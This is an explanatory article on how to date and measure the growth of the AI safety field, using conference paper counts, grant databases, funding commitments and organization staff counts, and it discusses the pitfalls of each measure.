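# Measuring when AI safety grew: data series, response lags and event-study designs

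## What it means to say that AI safety grew

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it is technical research on, for example, how to make a model do what its developers intend or how to read what goes on inside one. The rest is policy, advocacy and training new researchers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field's institutions back to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, estimates that two decades later a single funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), gave about $400 million to AI safety in one year.

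So the field grew. People disagree about when, and about what made it grow: ideas, money, or progress in AI itself.

The argument that ideas drove the growth of AI safety usually starts with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much smarter than people could escape human control. Burden and colleagues describe the attention it drew, together with the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), as a rallying cry for talent and funding. They say only that the book's publicity by itself "may have contributed".

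Other writers focus on funding. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* points to 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the effective altruism movement, made AI safety a priority area. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* attributes the field's move into the mainstream in 2022 partly to the Future Fund, a grantmaker that Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. That total is a poor guide to causes because it doesn't show whether the money arrived before or after the researchers.

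Progress in AI may also explain some of the growth. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that publications had risen since 2016 and assumed that deep learning caused part of the rise. A commenter on Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) argued that films like *The Terminator* spread the idea of dangerous machines long ago, and that given what language models can now do, the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without a safety movement. Someone replied that some of the movement's achievements would have happened anyway, but that "happening earlier is still better".

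That reply makes the dispute partly about dates, which can help settle it. If the number of researchers was already climbing steeply in 2021, the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, did not start the climb. If money drove the field's growth, grants should generally rise before staff, and staff before papers. If progress in AI drove it, growth should follow the release of striking new systems and appear even among researchers who never took a safety grant.

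*How much of ML research is about AI safety* analyzes every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences. It found a known safety organization or funder behind 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but behind only 150 of 954 in 2026. By its own estimate, the analysis missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the finding that most of the new papers came from outside the dedicated safety community. This counts against the simplest version of the funding explanation. It doesn't rule out that grants paid for the early work that made the topic respectable, and that outsiders then took it up without such funding.

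Dates can therefore rule out an explanation, but they rarely establish one. A funder who expects rapid progress may give money before the progress happens, so the grants come before the thing that motivated them. Papers appear after the decisions that led to them, so two series may turn upward in a different order from the events behind them. Several of the likely causes also occurred within months of each other. And the commenter asked how the years since 2015 would have gone without a safety movement, which nobody can observe.

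### Number, rate and share

Some of the disagreement about when AI safety grew comes from different meanings of "grew". It can mean that the number of researchers, papers or dollars, for example, increased. It can mean that the growth rate of that number increased. Or it can mean that safety became a larger share of something, such as all machine learning research.

These can have quite different dates. Suppose a field publishes the following papers (the numbers are invented):

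| Year | Safety papers | Growth in safety papers | All papers | Growth in all papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 1,000 | – | 10.0% |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 1,300 | 30% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 121 | 10% | 1,690 | 30% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 133 | 10% | 2,197 | 30% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 160 | 20% | 2,856 | 30% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 192 | 20% | 3,713 | 30% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 230 | 20% | 4,084 | 10% | 5.6% |
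| 8 | 276 | 20% | 4,492 | 10% | 6.1% |

The number of safety papers rose from year 2, the first year in which a rise could show. The growth rate rose in year 5. Safety's share of papers fell until year 6 and rose in year 7. It would be correct to say that safety "took off" in year 2, 5 or 7, depending on the measure. The share rose in year 7 because other research slowed down, not because anything changed in safety research. Someone who looked only at the first and last rows would see the share fall from 10% to 6.1% and conclude that safety had lost ground.

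In real data, too, the number of safety papers can rise while their share falls. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 26 safety papers in 2020 and 31 in 2021, an increase of 19%. The total number of accepted papers grew by 27% that year, so safety's share fell from 0.71% to 0.66%. The conferences accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, and 374 more in 2025 than in 2024, but the growth rate fell from 266% to 101%. Whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2025 therefore depends on whether it is measured in papers added or in percent.

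When growth is expressed as a multiple, growth in the number of safety papers equals growth in their share times growth in the total number of papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, 38 times as many. But the conferences also accepted 2.9 times as many papers overall, so safety's share grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Silva and Oduro report shares to keep the growth of the conferences out of the result.

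The correction matters because AI research as a whole has grown so much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth. Over that decade, a topic could have grown tenfold without increasing its share of the field.

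The number of people working on safety is the right measure when the question is whether enough people work on it, however many others work on something else. Share is the right measure for a claim that safety drew researchers away from other topics, or that AI researchers as a whole came to take it more seriously. Both measures depend on what a compiler counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which uses a much broader definition, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with US authors alone.

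### Stocks, flows and growth rates

A stock is what exists at a given date, such as the staff of all safety organizations on 1 January. A flow is what happens during a period, such as the people those organizations hire in a year. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an organization with 100 staff hires 30 people in a year and loses 10, ending the year with 120. The next year it hires 20 and loses 10, ending with 130. Its stock of staff rose in both years while its flow of new hires fell by a third, so "safety hiring is down" and "there have never been more safety researchers" would both be true of this organization.

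Stocks also respond slowly. If a funding shock cuts hiring to zero, the number of staff stays roughly the same until people leave, so a flow is usually better for dating a change. Flows are noisier, though, because one large grant can dominate a year's giving but is a much smaller share of the funder's cumulative giving.

The annual growth rate puts periods of different lengths on one footing. For a quantity that goes from N₁ to N₂ in t years, it is

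growth rate = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t) − 1

If 100 researchers become 144 in two years, the ratio is 1.44, its square root is 1.2, and the growth rate is 20% a year. Dividing the 44% gain by two would give 22%, which is too high because the second year's growth builds on the first year's. By the same formula, the tenfold rise in AI conference papers between 2014 and 2024 was growth of about 26% a year, or a doubling roughly every three years.

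An average annual growth rate can hide the change that someone wants to date. Silva and Oduro counted 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, which implies average growth of 107% a year. But their yearly counts imply growth of about 68% a year up to 2023, then 262% in 2024 and 121% in 2025. A reader who had only the end points could not tell that growth jumped in 2024.

Growth rates are also unreliable when the counts are small. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the fastest growth before 2024 came in 2020, when the number of safety papers rose by 189%, from 9 to 26. A handful of productive research groups could account for that increase.

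Charts of growth often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. If a field has 10, 20, 40 and then 80 people in successive years, the last step on an ordinary axis is four times as tall as the first, and the curve seems to take off near the end. On a logarithmic axis the points lie on a straight line because the growth rate is constant. The apparent take-off comes from the ordinary axis, and it would move ten years later if the record included another ten years of doubling.

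When a field grows at a constant percentage rate, the latest years always bring the largest additions, so they always feel like the turning point. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's memory of when a field "exploded". On a logarithmic axis, the line gets steeper when the growth rate rises. If a field starts with 10 people and adds 10 every year, the line flattens, because the growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, which is a problem for a field's earliest years if it produced nothing in some of them.

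### The available records

Half a dozen kinds of record can be used to date the growth of AI safety, and they measure different stages of it, namely attention, money, people and output. Growth often follows that order, as people first worry about a problem, then fund work on it, then hire, then publish. But a graduate student can write a safety paper with no grant, and a funder can create an organization before there is anyone to staff it.

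The longest usable funding record is the grants database of Coefficient Giving, which typically publishes an entry within a few months of making the grant. Other funders started later. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 and Manifund in 2023. A sum across funders therefore covers a different set of donors in almost every period.

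Attention is harder to measure. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report a survey in which people in the effective altruism movement rate how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to top priority. About 1,850 people answered in 2024, and the average rating for AI risk has risen steadily since the survey first included it. Because the respondents all belong to one movement, their answers don't indicate what AI researchers or the public think.

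Applications to training programs are one measure of how many people are trying to enter the field. The series with comparable published figures comes from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0, 878 for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0, which ran in summer 2026.

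| Series | What it counts | First usable year | How often new data appear | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Dollars that funders award in a year (flow) | 2015 | Continuously, a few months behind the grants | Money |
| Organizations and staff | Active organizations, and staff in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person's full-time work (stock) | 2010 | Irregularly; one widely read estimate dates from 2022 and its update from 2025 | People |
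| Training applications | Completed applications to MATS per cohort (flow) | 2024 | Every cohort, about twice a year | People |
| Conference papers | Accepted papers on safety, and their share of all accepted papers (flow) | 2019 | Yearly, as each conference publishes its list | Output |
| Forum posts | Posts about AI safety on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum, three discussion sites (flow) | 2009, 2014 and 2018 respectively | Continuously | Attention, and some output |
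| Surveys | Average priority that respondents give to AI risk | 2015 | Every two years since 2020 | Attention |

Testing whether an event changed a data series requires data from before the event. Only the staff lists and the LessWrong data start before *Superintelligence* was published. The conference counts start three years after Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, so they cannot be used to test whether that decision changed the number of conference papers.

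### Events that people credit

These are the events between 2014 and 2026 that come up most often in accounts of the field's growth, along with recent ones that later accounts may add.

- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and released an open letter on research priorities.
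- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks from written instructions.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
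- **February 2022:** The FTX Future Fund opened. It collapsed with FTX that November.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
- **May 2023:** The heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
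- **November 2023:** Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes.
- **May 2024:** At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.
- **January 2025:** A panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*.
- **April 2026:** Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, the first model to do so.
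- **2026:** The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, entered the field as a funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects it to give $250 million during the year, and expects Coefficient Giving to go from $400 million to $1 billion.

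## Building a funding series from grant databases

Grant records include dates and dollar amounts, so most arguments about money and the growth of AI safety start from a table of grants per year. Making one takes six steps: collect the funders' databases, decide which grants count as AI safety, remove money that appears twice, choose whether to count promises or payments, adjust for inflation, and mark the latest months as incomplete. Depending on these choices, published totals for Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million.

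### Collecting the databases

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, keeps a separate database for each of its funds. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases list the vast majority of grants. They omit the rare ones where publicity could endanger the grantee or undermine its work, and staff sometimes delay an entry until the grantee has made its own announcement. Some entries combine similar grants. One from the Open Philanthropy years covers two grants to an animal welfare group, totaling $3.3 million. Treating each entry as one grant therefore undercounts the grants and overestimates their average size.

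From 2012 to mid-2025, Coefficient Giving wrote a page for most grants with a short summary of the grantee's work. Later grants have thinner descriptions and are harder to sort by purpose, which may explain any apparent shift in the mix of grants in late 2025.

Other funders' records vary in quality. This table draws mainly on the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

| Funder | Active in AI safety | Public record | Main gap |
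|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Since 2015 | A database for each fund | Sensitive grants and some large recent ones |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Database of 700 grants worth $30.6 million | About 123 grants worth $4.9 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Since 2019 | Recommended grants from each round | Amounts can change after publication |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Archived copies of its website | Which grants it actually paid |
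| Manifund | Since 2023 | All projects | Little, because the platform is public by design |
| Longview Philanthropy | Founded 2018 | A total for all causes together | A full breakdown by fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | Since 2026 | Announcements | A list of its AI resilience grants |

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. About one in seven of those grants is missing from the public database. The new fund also plans to keep sensitive grants out of the database, but it will include them in its quarterly totals, so those reports will be the better source for annual sums.

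The FTX Future Fund's grant database went offline with its website. Using a surviving copy, McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The estimate excludes grants after 1 August because the bankruptcy forced many later recipients to return the money. It may still be too high, since the fund may not have paid every grant it listed. But omitting the fund would be a bigger mistake. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023, so a series without the Future Fund's $32 million would miss much of what donors offered the field in 2022.

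Combined databases save a lot of this work. *Announcing Trace* introduced one in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of funding and more than 4,500 grants. By November, it had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The extra $700 million includes old grants that the compilers had just found as well as new ones, so it doesn't measure three months' giving.

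Manifund's *Trace* also warns that AI assigned most of its cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. It itemizes only 9% of the $47 million it records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a donor-pooled fund that publishes no yearly accounts. A guessed total may help estimate the size of the field, but it can't show when funding changed, because whoever made the guess also decided how to divide it among the years. A series used to date changes should leave out guessed totals or show them separately.

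### Deciding what counts

The choice of definition does the most to explain why published totals disagree. Four totals for Open Philanthropy in 2024 show how far apart they can be:

| Source | What it counts | 2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Technical safety grants in the public database, part of the year | $28 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Giving by its technical AI safety team | $46 million |
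| McAleese | AI safety grants in the public database, checked in January 2025 | $63.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |

For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Barnes downloaded the grants Open Philanthropy had filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, judging mostly from their names. The remaining grants totaled $28 million, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. The $168 million figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

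Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical team's full-year total as $46 million, which helps break down the $140 million gap between the two figures. Barnes's figure is about $18 million below that total, partly because it is missing some months. Barnes's data imply about $9 million in grants outside evaluations so far that year, and Barnes projected $10.8 million for the full year, which is consistent with a database covering about ten months. Unpublished grants and errors in sorting by name could account for the rest of the $18 million.

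Most of the other $122 million arises because the funder's larger total includes security and fieldbuilding (training programs, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). Barnes did count fieldbuilding grants filed under AI risk, but the filter probably missed many grants from Coefficient Giving's separate team for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks.

The definition of technical funding affects the trend as well as the level. Excluding evaluations, Barnes found that technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83%. If evaluations kept their 68% share of technical grants, the 2024 projection including them would be about $34 million. That is still at least 46% below 2022, but much of the 83% drop comes from excluding evaluations, which the funder had moved into.

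For 2025, the outside estimate is higher than Coefficient Giving's own. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund to $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, for a total of $409 million. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The $58 million difference is probably partly because the GCR Opportunities Fund also pays for work on other risks. Policy grants may also contribute, because Coefficient Giving's description of its $351 million doesn't mention policy.

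The Navigating Transformative AI Fund's $324.3 million is $27 million less than the funder's total. Either some of the GCR Opportunities grants belong in that total, or the public lists lack at least $27 million of grants, or both. The bulletin takes the shortfall as a sign that the database is incomplete, which is plausible, but only the funder could say how much is missing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2024 are just as hard to reconcile. McAleese counted $19.86 million in grants, including $13.2 million for AI safety, while the fund's own chart shows $41 million. The chart covers all the "gifts and grants" the fund organized, so it may include money from outside the rounds McAleese counted.

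A compiler can't settle all of this but can still build a consistent series. By the funder's own figures, its technical safety funding grew 3.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the wider total grew 2.1-fold. Both increases support the claim that this funder's giving rose sharply in 2025. Taking each year from a different source can greatly exaggerate growth. Comparing Barnes's $28 million for 2024 with the bulletin's $409 million for 2025 would give 15-fold growth, most of it an artifact of switching sources.

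### Removing money counted twice

Money often passes through two funders before it reaches a researcher. According to McAleese, in 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million. Adding up both funders' grants counts the $3.1 million twice.

McAleese fixed this by subtracting the gift from Open Philanthropy's total, which counts the money when it reaches the final recipient. A compiler can instead keep the gift and delete the regrants it funded, which counts the money when it leaves the original donor. The second method is better for dating the donor's decision, but regrants are rarely labelled with the original source of their money.

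GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also directs Open Philanthropy money, so a funding series can count the same money under both. An earlier compiler of the data had deleted every GiveWell grant that named Open Philanthropy as a donor, which also removed other donors' contributions to many of those grants. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) instead checked the entries by hand and subtracted the overlap from Open Philanthropy's total.

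BlueDot Impact is harder to count because it is a training organization that also makes grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, has raised $71 million in all and had granted $9.15 million by November 2026. Outsiders can't trace which dollars went into grants and which into salaries. The practical solution is to count donations to BlueDot and exclude the grants it makes.

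Even without double counting, a compiler can mistake one donor's growth for another's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million of grants in 2025 and $63.13 million in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded it until then, provided $34.10 million of the 2026 sum, about as much as the total for 2025. The other $29.03 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. A series by donor would show almost no growth from Tallinn, whereas a series by fund would suggest that a second large source of money had nearly doubled.

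### Promises and payments

A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often over several years, and a payment is money that it has transferred. The bulletin cites a report by Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, that by September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million across all its programs but had paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's total could therefore differ almost fourfold depending on whether a compiler counts commitments or payments.

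Most grant databases record commitments. They seldom give payment dates, so a compiler who wants payments has to estimate them. The usual shortcut is to divide a grant evenly over its term:

estimated payment per year = amount of the grant / number of years

The table covers five real grants. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025, it gave $28.7 million over three years to the research organization FAR.AI, according to a copy of the database entry in the Longterm Wiki (2026). The $25.6 million for BlueDot in 2025 also covers three years. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The table uses $70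 million for the Redwood grant and starts each grant in the calendar year it was awarded.

| Year | Commitments ($ million) | Estimated payments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 54.3 | 20.3 |
| 2026 | 138.0 | 75.8 |
| 2027 | 0 | 75.8 |
| 2028 | 0 | 22.7 |

Both columns total $203.3 million. The small peak in 2021 disappears, as does the apparent collapse in 2022, when CHAI still had four years of funding to come. The 2026 peak falls by almost half and becomes a plateau that lasts through 2027. The commitments column shows zeros after 2026 only because the example includes no later grants.

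CHAI's grant was large for its time. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant up to 2024 at $257,000 and the average at $1.67 million, so a grant as large as CHAI's could dominate a year's commitments.

However, spreading grants over their terms blurs the date of a funding decision. Suppose a funder awards $30 million of new three-year grants every year. By the third year, it pays out $30 million a year, $10 million from each of three overlapping sets of grants. If it then doubles its annual awards to $60 million, commitments double at once, but payments rise to $40 million, then $50 million, then $60 million. A compiler who looked only at payments would see a gradual rise over three years instead of a single decision.

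Commitments are better for dating a change in a funder's plans, while spread payments are better for testing whether money could explain how many people worked in the field. The early totals in a spread series are too low, however, because the database doesn't include earlier grants that were still paying out.

Changes in grant length can also distort a commitments series. If a funder switches from one-year to three-year grants but keeps paying each organization the same amount per year, its commitments triple at the time of the switch. Commitments can also understate growth when a new grant covers a shorter period. Epoch AI's $68 million is more than double what it received over the previous four years, but it covers only three years, so annual support rose more than 2.6-fold, from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million.

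Some grants can't be spread across years without guessing how long they last. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, but didn't give a term in its announcement. The grant would add $80 million a year to the series if spread over two years, but $32 million a year if spread over five. It is better to calculate the series both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

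Even commitments are not always final. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the total for its 2026 main round by $1.45 million within weeks of announcing it, and publicly withdrew one recommendation after part of the money had been paid.

### Adjusting for inflation

Converting a grant to 2025 dollars means multiplying the amount by the 2025 price index and dividing by the index for the year of the grant. If a grant is spread over several years, each year's portion needs that year's index. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2015 and 2024, so without this adjustment, a funder's giving would seem to grow by about 3% a year even if it bought the same amount every year.

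The effect of inflation is small compared with the growth of a series that doubles in a year, but it matters for claims that funding held steady. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* gives inflation as one reason its figures for past years were higher than those in the compilation it replaced, which used older dollars. Two charts of the same grants can differ only because they use different years' dollars.

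Consumer prices are also a poor guide to the cost of research. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and salaries that can compete for top talent. If the cost of employing a researcher doubles, twice the money supports the same number of researchers, and a consumer price index won't reflect that increase. The staff counts are a better check than any deflator on whether more money supported more researchers.

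### Marking the latest months as incomplete

The last year of a funding series almost always looks too low, because some grants are not yet in the database. In mid-October 2026 this error was large enough to reverse the trend. The two Coefficient Giving funds that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tracks then listed $286.9 million for 2026, compared with $409.3 million for 2025, an apparent fall of 30%. Scaling up the 2026 figure to cover the remaining two and a half months would have given about $362 million, still a decline.

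In fact, giving was rising fast. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times its 2025 total. It had committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. The public lists for the first nine and a half months of 2026 held less than that August total, and they were missing, among other entries, the grants to Resolution and Redwood, which together were worth at least $230 million.

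The rise seems to have accelerated during 2026. In March, Coefficient Giving thought its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might concentrate on helping to start organizations that could absorb more money later. By September, most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made for work on global catastrophic risks were from 2026. Some of the billion dollars in commitments will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so the field could not spend all of it in 2026. The funder hasn't published the split by year.

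Extrapolating a full-year total from part of a year works only if the database already includes all the grants for those months. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* assumed that GiveWell's grants were complete to the end of June 2025 and doubled them. On that basis, it reported that effective altruism funding had declined steadily since 2022. Commenters then pointed to a much higher forecast from GiveWell and to signs that Open Philanthropy's database lacked up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The author added the new figures and withdrew the conclusion.

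However, the correction also made the recent years no longer comparable with the earlier ones, as noted in the update. The new Open Philanthropy totals for 2024 and 2025 included grants that the funder hadn't yet published or never would, while the totals for earlier years still came from the public database. Anyone who tested that series for a break would likely find one in 2024, when the source changed.

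Comparisons between years are safer when the data were saved at the same point in each year. A compiler who saved the database in October 2025 can compare its total for 2025 with the total it listed for 2026 in October 2026. Both totals will be too low, but by about the same proportion if the funder publishes grants at a steady pace. The pace may not have been steady in 2026, since so many of the largest grants were missing. If it wasn't, the funder's own total is the best evidence, and the chart should mark the database figure for that year as provisional.

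Old copies of a database also help because entries change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff moved some grants to another year or category. Every published series should give the date its data was downloaded.

### Money outside the databases

Grant databases contain very little information about what AI companies spend on their own safety research. McAleese estimated this spending for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese thought this was probably too low because companies spend so much on computing. Open Philanthropy was giving about $46 million a year at the time, so company spending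 was already too large to leave out of a funding series. The estimate doesn't show how much that spending has grown since.

Including or excluding such spending can change the total as much as a real boom or bust. A commenter projected $189 million for the whole field in 2024, while McAleese later counted $111.2 million. Most of that gap comes from differences in coverage rather than disappointing growth, since the projection included $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, which the later count left out. The projection also expected the Future of Life Institute to give $30 million, while McAleese's estimate was $5 million.

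Government programs are easier to find than company budgets but often mix public and private money. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. It has announced its first 60 awards. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that also funds safety research directly. They haven't published their separate contributions, so anyone who adds the project's total to its backers' totals may count some money twice and can't correct for it exactly. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned $20 million for a safety program over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

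Companies also give grants to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total from a fund that the leading AI companies set up together. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. If this promise were added to a series of cash grants at face value, it would exceed the total that most other funders have ever given.

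Grants from general foundations are easy to miss because these foundations file AI safety under other headings. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The foundation listed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance, so a search for AI safety by funding area would find neither. The gap probably grows as the subject becomes respectable and more general foundations fund it. If so, a series drawn only from specialist funders will miss part of the growth in its latest years.

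Gifts from individuals raise the problem of timing again. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the end of 2024. A series that counted the gift as 2021 funding would peak far above every other year until 2026, even though very little of the money reached researchers in 2021. The institute's grants page for 2025 lists eight grants worth $7.08 million.

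## Counting organizations and staff from founding and closure dates

To estimate how many people worked on AI safety each year, which grant data don't show, compilers list the field's organizations, note when each one opened and closed, and add up the staff of those active in that year. The best-known list is in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It includes 70 technical organizations, 67 of which were active in September 2025 with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and 49 organizations in policy, governance and advocacy with about 500. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Exponential curves fitted to 2010–2025 give annual growth of 24% in technical organizations and 21% in their staff.

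The headcounts are informed guesses that McAleese made after looking at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profile and publications. Mistakes are easy to make this way. Apart Research, a nonprofit, was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, until a reader pointed out the duplicate. It now has one row with 30 FTEs. That leaves 69 technical organizations in the table, so the totals of 70 and 67 are probably one too high.

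The non-technical figures are less reliable. The table lists 45 organizations and 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than in the text. McAleese also fitted a straight line to these figures and reported growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line doesn't have a constant percentage growth rate.

The rows of the technical table give this yearly series, with closures removed at the end of the year:

| Year | New organizations | Active organizations | FTEs, at each organization's listed size |
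|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 56 |
| 2016 | 5 | 10 | 108 |
| 2017 | 1 | 11 | 110 |
| 2018 | 2 | 13 | 134 |
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 134 |
| 2020 | 3 | 16 | 154 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 264 |
| 2022 | 14 | 39 | 386 |
| 2023 | 10 | 49 | 522 |
| 2024 | 15 | 61 | 580 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 66 | 604 |

The number of new organizations tripled in 2021, before the Future Fund opened and well before ChatGPT was released. If the founding dates are right, neither started the rise.

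### Which organizations to include

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes organizations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. McAleese found them with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. In a comment on the EA Forum copy, a researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley research group, objected that the count misses people who work on AI safety outside AI safety organizations. Many academics do safety research without calling it that, and the list also left out several Chinese groups that do use the name. McAleese agreed that the total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

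Counting only dedicated safety organizations can misdate the field's growth as well as understate its size. Most recent safety papers at the large machine learning conferences come from outside the known safety organizations. If those outside researchers entered the field mainly after 2022, the count will miss much of the later growth and overstate the importance of the early 2020s.

The same rule can also make the count too high. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge with 25 FTEs. A staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of the center's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, since it also studies ethics and the humanities. A compiler must decide whether to count everyone at a broad institute or only the share who work on safety, and apply that choice to every year. An institute can also add to the field without hiring, by moving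 existing staff onto AI safety.

Five active organizations, including OpenAI and Epoch AI, appear in both of McAleese's tables because they do both kinds of work. Their staff counts from the two tables can be added together, but a total of the rows would include each of these organizations twice.

### When an organization begins

An organization can date its founding from its first discussions, legal registration, first grant, first full-time employee or public announcement, which can be years apart. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, but McAleese dates it to 2016. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, looks back over ten years in its annual report for 2025, whereas McAleese gives its founding year as 2018. GovAI developed inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent only in 2021, so several founding dates are defensible.

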